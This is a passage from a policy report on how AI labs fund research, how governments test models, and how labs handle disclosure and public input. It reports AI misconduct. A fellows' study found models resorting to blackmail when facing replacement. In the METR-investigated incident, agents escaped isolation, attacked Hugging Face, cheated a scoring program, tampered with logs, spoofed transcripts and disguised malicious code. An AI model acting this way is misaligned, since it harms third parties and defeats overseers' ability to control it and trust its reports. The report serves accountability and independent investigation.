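Anthropic has promised much more. Amodei announced $350 million with the company's policy proposals in June 2026, but only $200 million of it is for research. The other $150 million pays for a fellowship described in Anthropic's *Claude Corps*. It will train 1,000 people early in their careers to use Claude and pay them $85,000 each to spend a year at nonprofits such as food banks and YMCAs. Gamboa (2026), in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*, quotes the objection that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". The fellowship doesn't pay people to study AI policy, though it may win Anthropic goodwill and customers.

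The remaining $200 million goes to the Economic Futures Research Fund, which grew out of a programme of small awards. In 2025 Anthropic offered economists $10,000 to $50,000 each, plus $5,000 in credits, and asked them to share their findings within six months. Its economics team planned to make 20 to 50 awards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*, so the cash could not have exceeded $2.5 million. The new fund will mostly support projects of $5 million to $30 million, according to Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), which is enough for about seven to 40 projects. The smallest award it will consider is as large as the whole cash budget for OpenAI's 14 policy grants.

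Awards of this size can pay for research that small ones can't. Anthropic suggests, for example, giving people enough money to live on for a long period and studying what happens to their work, health and families. But individuals can't apply on their own behalf, and few small organisations could manage a project costing $5 million. Anthropic says it found it hard to manage many small grants at once. A few universities and large research institutes will probably receive most of the money. A centre that hires 20 people on one grant will also depend on its funder far more than a professor who once received $30,000.

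Many of the fund's priorities come from Anthropic's economic policy framework, including changes to unemployment insurance and new accounts that would give people a stake in AI-driven growth. Anthropic will consider other subjects but says it is more likely to fund work that fits its list. Some of the listed research could support policies that would be expensive for Anthropic. For example, one suggested project would compare taxes for sharing the gains from AI, including a tax on computing power.

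OpenAI attracts economists mainly with data that no other funder can offer. In June, it launched its Economic Research Exchange to let outside researchers study how people use its products (OpenAI 2026). A six-month project receives $70,000, including the assistant's pay, about as much as an average policy grant. OpenAI lists 19 researchers in 14 teams in the first group, from universities including Harvard, Chicago, Columbia and Yale. Their possible subjects include some that are awkward for the company, such as whether AI concentrates markets and makes firms dependent on a few platforms.

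Both labs also employ academics. Three professors work part-time at OpenAI as economists in residence. Anthropic hired the economist Anton Korinek for the Anthropic Institute, its research unit on AI's effects on society, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Readers can easily see that an employee works for a lab, but they may not realise that a professor quoted under a university's name has a lab grant and confidential data unless the professor or journalist mentions it.

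### Safety fellowships

The safety fellowships are partly training programmes, and Anthropic's is also a route to a job. Anthropic reports that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025 and that more than 35% of those from past cohorts later joined the company full-time. Its researchers suggest projects, and fellows choose among them and develop them with a mentor. At Anthropic's advertised rates for 2026, four months of pay and computing come to about $125,000 per fellow, well above the average cash grant that OpenAI gave to organisations for policy research.

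Fellows can publish results that embarrass their funder, and over 65% have published work from the programme. In one project, they tested 16 models from several companies, including Anthropic, in simulated workplaces, and some of the models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. About a third of fellows get a job at Anthropic, which gives those who want one a reason to please its staff, but the staff may be most impressed by someone who finds a serious flaw.

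The programme now also has a track at the Anthropic Institute for economics and policy, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). An advertisement for this kind of work, which Jobgether reposted, sought people who could "take direction" and didn't need to pursue their own research agenda. These fellows are closer to temporary staff than to independent scholars with a grant.

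OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship on 6 April, the same day as its industrial policy paper. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors for almost five months and must produce substantial work, such as a paper or a dataset. They receive API credits but can't use OpenAI's internal systems, so they will mostly study what other outsiders can. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports that OpenAI had closed three internal safety teams between May 2024 and February 2026. Temporary fellows can't replace staff who see models before release, although they may find it easier to publish.

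MATS, a nonprofit, runs a fellowship that doesn't depend on one company. It pairs fellows with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several independent groups, and offers $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing. Lab employees still help to set the subjects, but a fellow who wants to study something that one lab dislikes can ask other mentors.

### Foundations and pooled funds

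The OpenAI Foundation could eventually outspend every other programme here. Siddarth and Zaremba's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* announced an initial $250 million in May 2026 for measuring AI's economic effects, helping workers and testing new ways to share the gains. About a week later, Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* said the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and research on young people. The model safety work is meant to include independent institutions that evaluate models, so the foundation may pay organisations that judge OpenAI's products.

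The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, but it owns OpenAI stock and shares directors with the company, so passing the money through it does little to separate those organisations from OpenAI. Zaremba promised to name the first recipients of resilience funding soon, but in November none of the ten headlines on the foundation's news page was about them.

The foundation has given local charities much more freedom. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 community organisations. The average grant was about $195,000, nearly three times the cash in an average policy grant. Unrestricted money would suit policy researchers too, because they could then decide which of a lab's ideas, if any, deserved attention.

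A pooled fund can keep donors from choosing the recipients if someone else runs it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies paid for the AI Safety Fund. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, managed it at first. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, an industry body the labs founded, took over the fund.

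The AI Safety Fund's first round supported only research on models already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This made projects easier to run because researchers could use public products, but it excluded the unreleased models that governments most want to test. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reserves the remaining money for "narrowly-scoped" projects on urgent problems.

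The Alignment Project separates donors from project selection better than any other programme in the table. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, oversees selection, and OpenAI has said that its contribution won't influence the choice of projects, according to Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total reported in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as backers, alongside governments and philanthropies. The first round funded 60 projects, and grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. The separation is incomplete because the institute also tests the labs' models and needs their cooperation to get access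 before release.

### Philanthropic funders and their own ties

Philanthropies paid for much of the research on AI safety and policy before the labs had large grant programmes. The most important has been Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has funded technical research, university centres, think tanks and training for people who want to work on AI policy.

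Coefficient Giving has long had close ties to the labs. In 2017 it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and its leader, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined Anthropic himself in 2025. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient Giving to lead the OpenAI Foundation's health grants, according to *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in AI Safety and Health Grants* (Cummings, 2026).

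Other donors have similar connections. Jaan Tallinn, a philanthropic backer of the AI Safety Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, founded Schmidt Sciences, which supports both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project.

Despite these ties, philanthropies have funded the labs' opponents. Open Philanthropy gave millions of dollars to the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed. The philanthropies' influence over which subjects get studied is a stronger concern. They have concentrated on catastrophic risks, as have the labs' safety proposals, so a researcher who studies AI in hiring may find little support from either the philanthropies or the labs.

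The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helped to start, influences policy more directly than grants for reports, which legislators may never read. It pays technology specialists to spend a year or more in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks, and those in congressional offices may help write bills. Politico reported on the programme in October 2023, and critics said that it drew Congress's attention towards distant catastrophes and away from present harms. Horizon has said that its funders play no part in choosing or placing fellows. Host offices decide what the fellows work on and gain expertise that they couldn't otherwise afford.

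Politico reported in December 2023 that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for a group of AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Although the association acted as an intermediary, the companies had a direct interest in the bills that the fellows' offices were considering.

The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit, received more than 3,700 applications for its 2026 policy fellowships, according to its *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. One of the resulting proposals would have government-funded research centres check the results of classified tests of frontier models, because those centres can't take money from the developers. According to the proposal, unpublished criteria for early access to powerful models could lead to regulatory capture. Both subjects are closer to overseeing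 labs than anything in OpenAI's August list.

### What funders decide and what recipients keep

A funder can shape a field without influencing anyone's conclusions, by choosing which questions to fund, who may apply, who wins, how long the work lasts and whether to fund more afterwards. In most of the labs' own programmes, the company makes all of these decisions.

Outside advisers could reduce that control. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth invited proposals on AI and workers in 2024. Its *Promoting competition and supporting workers in an era of AI innovation* (2024) named a five-member advisory committee, including the economists Daron Acemoglu and Jason Furman, so applicants could see whose judgement might matter. OpenAI's August announcement names no reviewers. Anthropic and the London School of Economics once jointly selected researchers to present at a symposium.

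A six-month grant gives researchers enough time to model a tax or compare state electricity policies, but not to find out whether people who lose their jobs to AI recover. A think tank with such a grant will soon need new money, and none of the labs' programmes guarantees renewal. Anthropic says it is especially interested in pilots that it could expand dramatically "if they show promise", which gives recipients a reason to emphasise promising results.

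Publication terms vary more. Anthropic wants recipients of its large grants to share what they learn publicly at key stages, which makes unwelcome findings harder to suppress. OpenAI (2026) leaves study design and analysis to the economists in its Exchange, but they must share interim findings and go through an agreed review before publishing. OpenAI's stated reasons are accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The privacy check is hard to object to, since the data come from people's use of its products, but "appropriate context" is a much vaguer reason.

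Suppose an economist in the Exchange finds that companies hire fewer graduates after adopting ChatGPT. OpenAI couldn't choose a different statistical method, but it could ask for more context, and if that delayed the paper by a month, it might miss a vote in Congress. The published terms don't specify a deadline for the review or who would settle a disagreement, though the signed contracts may specify both. A contract could give OpenAI 30 days to identify private data or factual errors and then leave the economist free to publish.

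## What can governments and outsiders learn without the labs' cooperation?

Outsiders can learn a lot about the models labs sell, but very little about unreleased models or accidents inside the labs. The European Union can demand access to models by law, while American and British testers rely on voluntary agreements with the labs. American intelligence agencies seem to know much more than one would expect from those agreements, but have kept most of it from the public.

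### What the labs keep to themselves

| Information | What the lab has | What outsiders can get without its help |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Newer models than the public can use, and versions without safeguards | Nothing before release, then only the version with safeguards |
| Training records | The data, the computing power used, and the tests a model failed along the way | Estimates based on hardware, published papers and the finished model's behaviour |
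| Usage data | Conversations, customer records and attempts at misuse | Surveys of workers and companies, and payroll records |
| Internal incidents | Logs of what the models did, and staff reports | Accounts from victims and whistleblowers |

Outsiders can still learn a lot by testing public models. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, gave about 30 frontier models 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The best models got about 67% right, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, and models usually answered even when they recognised that the answer could be dangerous. Scale developed the test with CAISI and keeps the questions secret, because a model can do well on a published test just from having seen it in training. But Scale isn't a complete outsider, since Meta bought 49% of the company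 in 2025.

A test like this can't show what a model would do without its safeguards, and the lab can change the model the next day. Labs' terms of use also often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a researcher who tries may lose access. Open models avoid these problems because anyone can download and alter them. In September 2025 CAISI published a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without needing the company's permission.

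Outsiders can also study AI's effects without testing a model. In August 2025, three Stanford economists used records from the payroll company ADP to show that employment had fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. But to separate jobs that AI automates from jobs in which it assists people, they used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude.

### How three governments get access

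| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal power to demand documents and access, backed by fines |
| Budget | $10 million a year | About £66 million a year | No separate figure for testing; about €9 million set aside for outside technical help |
| Staff | A small team with no permanent director | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work |
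| Publication | Has stopped publishing its test reports | Publishes research and some test results | Must protect trade secrets and has no general duty to publish evaluations |

CAISI's access began with agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. The agreements covered major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. However, Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that they were not legally binding. Later that year, the American and British institutes published joint reports on a model from each company.

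CAISI has since become less open. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that CAISI no longer published its findings, and that in August members of Congress had begun asking why. One director lasted days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in. The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

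In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the agency more money and influence. Outsiders can't tell who was right without published results.

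The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government communications, now has a larger role than CAISI in some of this testing. Under Trump's June 2026 order, the NSA's director sets the classified standard for dangerous cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The administration finished its testing framework by the beginning of August, but it was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* on 10 September. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or reveal who took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Sam Altman mentioned it in an interview.

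The reviews are formally voluntary, and the order disclaims any power to require licences or approval before release (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*). Yet *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". Both accounts can be true, because a company may do what an agency asks even if the agency has no formal power over it. But VandeHei doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't judge whether the government was protecting the public, favouring one company or making mistakes.

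The British institute has no legal right to test a model, but it has eight times CAISI's budget and publishes more. Its December 2025 trends report drew on tests of more than 30 models without saying which model produced which result. Readers could see how quickly capabilities were rising, but the report didn't help them compare companies. The institute needs the labs' goodwill to test their next models, which may be one reason it withholds such details.

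The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can ask for access to the source code and fine a company that refuses. A scientific panel can also alert the office to a risk. But the AI Act mainly covers models on the European market, so the office may struggle to use these powers on a model that an American lab uses only internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

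### Staff who move between labs and governments

Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of CAISI's predecessor and announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. She left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic, where she has worked on spreading AI's benefits. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, then at a nonprofit he founded, and joined the same government institute in 2024. He is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025.

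American law usually lets former officials take a job with any employer, but it restricts what they can do for that employer. They may never represent it before the government in a specific matter, such as a contract, that they worked on personally and substantially as officials. Senior officials also can't lobby their old department for a year, though they can still advise their new colleagues behind the scenes on how officials there think. New officials generally have to stay out of specific matters involving anyone they worked for in the previous year. Christiano had left OpenAI in 2021, so that rule would not have kept him away from OpenAI's models in 2024. The British committee that reviewed Sunak's appointments told him not to lobby the government for either company until July 2026, two years after he left office.

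Longer bans would make it harder for former officials to profit from their government contacts, but they would also discourage specialists from joining the government. CAISI can already barely afford specialists. If each researcher cost $500,000 a year, its entire budget would cover 20 people and no computing. A narrower rule could bar officials from negotiating for a job with a lab while they are testing its models, and require publication of the date they withdrew from that work.

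### What the labs publish about themselves

A lab's system card is often the only public evidence of how a model behaved before release. Readers usually can't repeat the most important tests, because those use versions of the model without safeguards, and they can't see tests that the lab left out. Until recently, companies decided when to publish. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks after releasing the model in March 2025, and xAI published one for Grok 4 more than a month after release. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a risk summary with each release, so a similar delay could lead to a fine, but they don't have to publish the underlying results.

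The labs' economic data have different gaps. Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, uses Claude to sort conversations by the work tasks they resemble, so that employees don't have to read them. The first report covered about a million conversations on consumer plans. In 43% of them, people handed a task over to Claude, which Anthropic calls automation, and in the rest, people and Claude worked on the task together. Later that year, Anthropic studied companies that connect Claude to their own software and found that automation accounted for 77%. Both figures can be accurate, but a legislator who saw only the first would think AI was replacing much less work than one who saw the second. Anthropic releases summary data that others can reanalyse, but not the conversations, so outsiders can't check how well Claude sorted them.

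OpenAI published a similar study in September 2025, based on more than a million ChatGPT conversations, and found that over 70% were unrelated to work. The study left out business accounts, which are probably used more for work. Neither company's data show what happened to the users afterwards. If conversations about bookkeeping doubled, accountants might be taking on more clients, or their employers might be about to replace them.

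A lab also decides which findings to publish. In December 2025, WIRED reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist who had worked on the ChatGPT study, had left OpenAI that September. In a parting message to colleagues, he wrote that the economics team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Other people told WIRED that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. OpenAI replied that the team did rigorous research to help the company, policymakers and the public understand AI's effects, including possible disruption. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that OpenAI should discuss hard subjects but should also build solutions, because it puts AI into the world.

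The report is evidence of a disagreement inside OpenAI, but most of its sources were anonymous and no suppressed paper has become public. A list of every study the team started, with its publication date or the reason for dropping it, would help settle whether OpenAI suppressed research. Anthropic has a similar conflict of interest. Amodei wrote in June that the company would use its research unit, the Anthropic Institute, to develop its views on how governments should respond to mass unemployment.

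*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains how a company can mislead without faking anything. Most of its examples concern social media. Meta's researchers used a lenient 10% significance threshold when they looked for benefits to users' well-being, while studies of possible harm during the 2020 election corrected for the number of outcomes tested. One of those studies found that votes for Trump fell by 2.6% among people who stopped using the platform. The result wasn't significant after the correction, but it would have been under the standard Meta had used for benefits. Such corrections are good practice in a study with many outcomes, so the problem is the inconsistency. Readers could spot it only because both kinds of study were public.

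### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders examine the records after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They write in the opening of their report, which appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they point out.

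The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test in which models must exploit software flaws. About 1,200 of them, each supposedly isolated, found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they developed a universal way to cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, partly through attempts to tamper with logs.

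The investigation improved on OpenAI's first account. In July the company reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Better protection for the answers would not have removed that motive. METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so a company that relied on its agents' own records could misunderstand what they had done.

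OpenAI limited the inquiry in several ways. Readers who discussed the full report on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, quote some of METR's own caveats:

- OpenAI first planned for two days of access, then invited the team back twice because the early data had gaps.
- The team couldn't question the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
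- The inquiry focused on 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI had defined as the incident.
- There was too much material to read by hand, so the team relied largely on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the attack.

The last of these had a visible effect. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. The AI system that summarised the episode for METR didn't make the deception clear, and a second system suggested that the first might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was. METR caught this case, but it couldn't check every summary.

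The report seems to have been at least partly independent, since METR published embarrassing findings and described the limits of its own work, although some readers argued that it was not independent at all because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite METR back. But OpenAI chose the boundaries of the investigation, and METR couldn't establish how the agents' training had produced this behaviour. Because the inquiry was confined to one week, it also couldn't show how common the behaviour was. Commenters pointed out that agents had also compromised OpenAI's own systems outside that week.

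### The encryption findings

In 2026, AI labs found weaknesses in encryption and disclosed them in three different ways. In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected systems in use, so publication carried little risk.

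In November Anthropic took more care with findings about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. It shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing four papers on 30 November. A group of more than 20 cryptographers concluded that the main attack fell far short of breaking the current standards. Rumours had spread before publication, and thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes a complaint that weeks of secrecy had caused needless panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, puts more of the blame on commentators who didn't wait for the papers.

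The third set of findings is still secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government, consulted it on what to disclose, and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or exact timelines. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but they planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years early.

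The public has some evidence that the discovery is real. The technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called it new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. Google and Mozilla also announced they would move away from P-256, a widely used older standard. That hints at where the weakness lies, but without the proof, independent cryptographers can't check how serious it is or how long a fix can wait.

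The government couldn't fully control the research either. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the labs to pause it, but that it is unclear whether all of them did. In *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), AFP interpreted the joint statement as a sign that OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing the research.

The labs' statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because defenders need time to respond. But she opposes slowing the research, since nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption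 products.

The labs used her argument to defend continued research. She also writes that much of cryptography's strength comes from open inquiry and independent review, which counts against indefinite secrecy. Software researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Ninety days would be too short here, because replacing encryption across the internet takes years. But the labs could commit to a date for reviewing the secrecy, or let a few independent cryptographers check the results confidentially, as Anthropic did with the lattice papers.

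The cryptographers who reviewed those papers also asked labs to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort each attempt took. This information would help engineers choose safer systems, though a complete list of the systems that resisted would also point attackers to the ones that didn't.

### What each remedy would reveal

Researchers would learn most about how people use AI if they had a legal right to the labs' internal data. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request such data from very large online platforms and search engines. With a similar right to AI labs' data, an economist could check by hand how Claude had sorted a sample of conversations, or study whether heavy users kept their jobs. The conversations are private, so researchers would probably have to work in secure facilities. Voluntary access is easier to arrange but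 less dependable. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that most social media companies gave researchers extensive data in the mid-2010s, but X and Meta have since closed or restricted important research tools.

A weaker right would protect researchers from losing their accounts or facing lawsuits when they test safeguards in good faith. It would place little burden on the labs, but researchers could find faults only in public models. Governments could also collect more of their own data on how AI affects jobs. Amodei has called for more investment in government statistics, which wouldn't depend on what labs chose to release.

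Incident reporting would reveal failures that have no outside witness. Hugging Face, a separate company, could have noticed the attack by itself, but nobody outside OpenAI would notice a break-in confined to OpenAI's computers. The state laws require reports only of very serious incidents. METR wants companies to log all such misbehaviour and open the worst cases to independent investigators, or at least let them review the company's own findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In American aviation, a government board decides the scope of an accident investigation and writes the report, while the manufacturer supplies expertise. An AI investigator with those powers could have looked beyond 13 July without being invited.

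Reports to a government agency don't automatically reach the public. From 2027, California will publish anonymous summaries of the incident reports it receives, which should show whether incidents are becoming more common but not which companies had them.

More public testing capacity would let governments check the labs' claims instead of relying on their system cards. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has started a programme that grades models on data it does not release (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But serious investigations are expensive. OpenAI provided the computing for METR's investigation, worth about $400,000 at list prices. Paying for that would have taken 4% of CAISI's annual budget, before any salaries.

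The public would learn little from funding alone if the results stayed secret. For each review, the government could publish the model's name, the risks tested, whether it asked for changes and whether the company made them, while keeping the test questions classified. This would cost almost nothing. If the government had started in August, outsiders would already know which models the administration had turned back.

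## What happens to the public's answers when a lab asks for them?

OpenAI and Anthropic have asked well over 100,000 people what they want from AI. The answers have led to a few documented changes in how the companies want their models to behave, but no documented change in the policies they ask governments to adopt. US agencies that write rules must consider public comments, although they often cite a comment without changing the rule.

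| Channel | Who sets the question? | Who answers? | Who reads the answers? | Who must respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company inbox | The company | Anyone who hears about it | Company staff | Nobody |
| Invited event | The company | People it admits | Mostly the people in the room | Nobody |
| Representative survey or assembly | The organiser, though participants can sometimes add questions | A sample chosen to resemble the public | Researchers, and everyone else if they publish the data | Nobody, unless the organiser promises to |
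| Government consultation | A public agency | Anyone | Officials and usually the public | The agency, if it is making a binding rule |

### OpenAI's inbox

When OpenAI published its industrial policy paper on 6 April 2026, it opened an inbox and invited people to refine or challenge the paper's ideas. It had closed the inbox by 9 June. In an update that day, OpenAI thanked people for more than 400 responses and said it was reviewing potential grant recipients. It does not appear to have published the responses, a summary of them or any changes they led to, so outsiders can't tell which ideas people disliked or how many responses came from companies.

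In August OpenAI gave the same figure, more than 400, for responses to its call for grant proposals. These may be largely the same submissions, but OpenAI hasn't explained how the two figures are related. The comments have no known use unless they were also responses to the grant call, in which case their only known use was to choose 14 grants.

One of the paper's 20 ideas was to create "structured, representative processes" for public participation in designing AI systems. OpenAI collected comments on the paper through an inbox, which is neither structured nor representative. The idea concerned the design of AI systems, not comments on a policy paper, so OpenAI didn't break a promise. Some responses may have contained confidential project plans, but OpenAI could have published a short summary of the main criticisms without disclosing those plans.

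### The Forum and the Workshop

OpenAI runs online and in-person talks for the OpenAI Forum, which it describes as a community of 70,000 "AI experts and enthusiasts". Sam Altman and two colleagues discussed the policy paper there on the day it came out. The paper's page on the Forum had no comments in July. None of the 30 events on the Forum's programme from July to December has a title that refers to the paper. Most are about careers, using OpenAI's products, or AI in particular fields, such as drug discovery and sport.

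Some Forum events are closed to the public. For OpenAI's *Building the Future of AI*, a day of talks and working sessions scheduled for 17 June, members had to request an invitation. The ten speakers included two OpenAI employees and four leaders from US national laboratories, among them the directors of Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. The questions for the working sessions were which grand challenges frontier AI could help to solve and what stood in the way. Those questions are useful, but they rest on the assumption that people should use more AI. Someone who thought a laboratory should use less of it would have had to challenge the agenda before answering.

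The Workshop, OpenAI's venue in Washington, opened in May 2026. In *OpenAI to open first DC office to push policy goals*, Albergotti (2025) had described it as a policy hub and showroom where some visitors would get product previews. An OpenAI representative told him, "our technology is our best advocate". Hoodline's *OpenAI turns Penn Quarter office into AI showroom for power brokers* (2026) describes demonstration stations where policymakers can try the tools. According to OpenAI's *Intelligence as a Utility*, the first outside visitors were high school students, and sessions for older adults and veterans followed that week.

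Officials who have used a model can probably regulate it better than those who have only read about it. But at the Workshop they learn from the company they may have to regulate, in a setting likely to persuade them if Kwak's account of cultural capture is right. The visitors mostly receive information, and OpenAI has announced no procedure for recording what they say.

### OpenAI's experiments with public input

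OpenAI's more formal efforts began with *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The winners built tools such as video discussions and public audits of models. VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR* reports that the teams found people's opinions could change from day to day and that recruiting across digital and cultural divides was hard.

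According to Rappler, 85% of one team's participants supported a clause under which a policy should be expanded and updated regularly as new issues arose. Almost any company could accept that clause without changing anything, so the broad agreement is weak evidence that the public could settle a real dispute. The grants did lead OpenAI to plan a process for using public input to train its models.

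In 2025 OpenAI tried out such a process on its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. Early pilots with about 1,000 people were not representative but influenced some changes, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort that August, with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all of them had to be able to read English. It worked like this:

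1. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and generated four responses to each.
2. Each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts, ranked the responses and explained the ranking.
3. An AI model ranked the same responses according to its reading of the Model Spec.
4. Researchers and AI models looked for disagreements between the two rankings and turned them into proposed changes.
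5. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest.

Participants agreed with the AI model's ranking about 80% of the time. OpenAI concluded that people largely agreed with the Model Spec, but it hadn't asked them to read and comment on the whole document. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from human preference data. The model may therefore have agreed with people partly because of that training rather than the Model Spec's contents.

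The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content. The reviewers also considered risks that participants hadn't been asked about, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. Such risks are a good reason not to adopt every popular proposal. But OpenAI didn't check the final wording with the participants, so they couldn't correct a misreading.

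OpenAI did publish its data, and Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) later released *CoVal*, which includes about 15,000 criteria, many of them written by participants, for judging responses to 986 prompts. In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new responses to some of the prompts. In a little over 60% of cases, scores based on the criteria correctly predicted which of two responses a person would prefer, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Outsiders can use the criteria to compare what participants wanted with what OpenAI's models do.

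### Anthropic's constitution and its surveys

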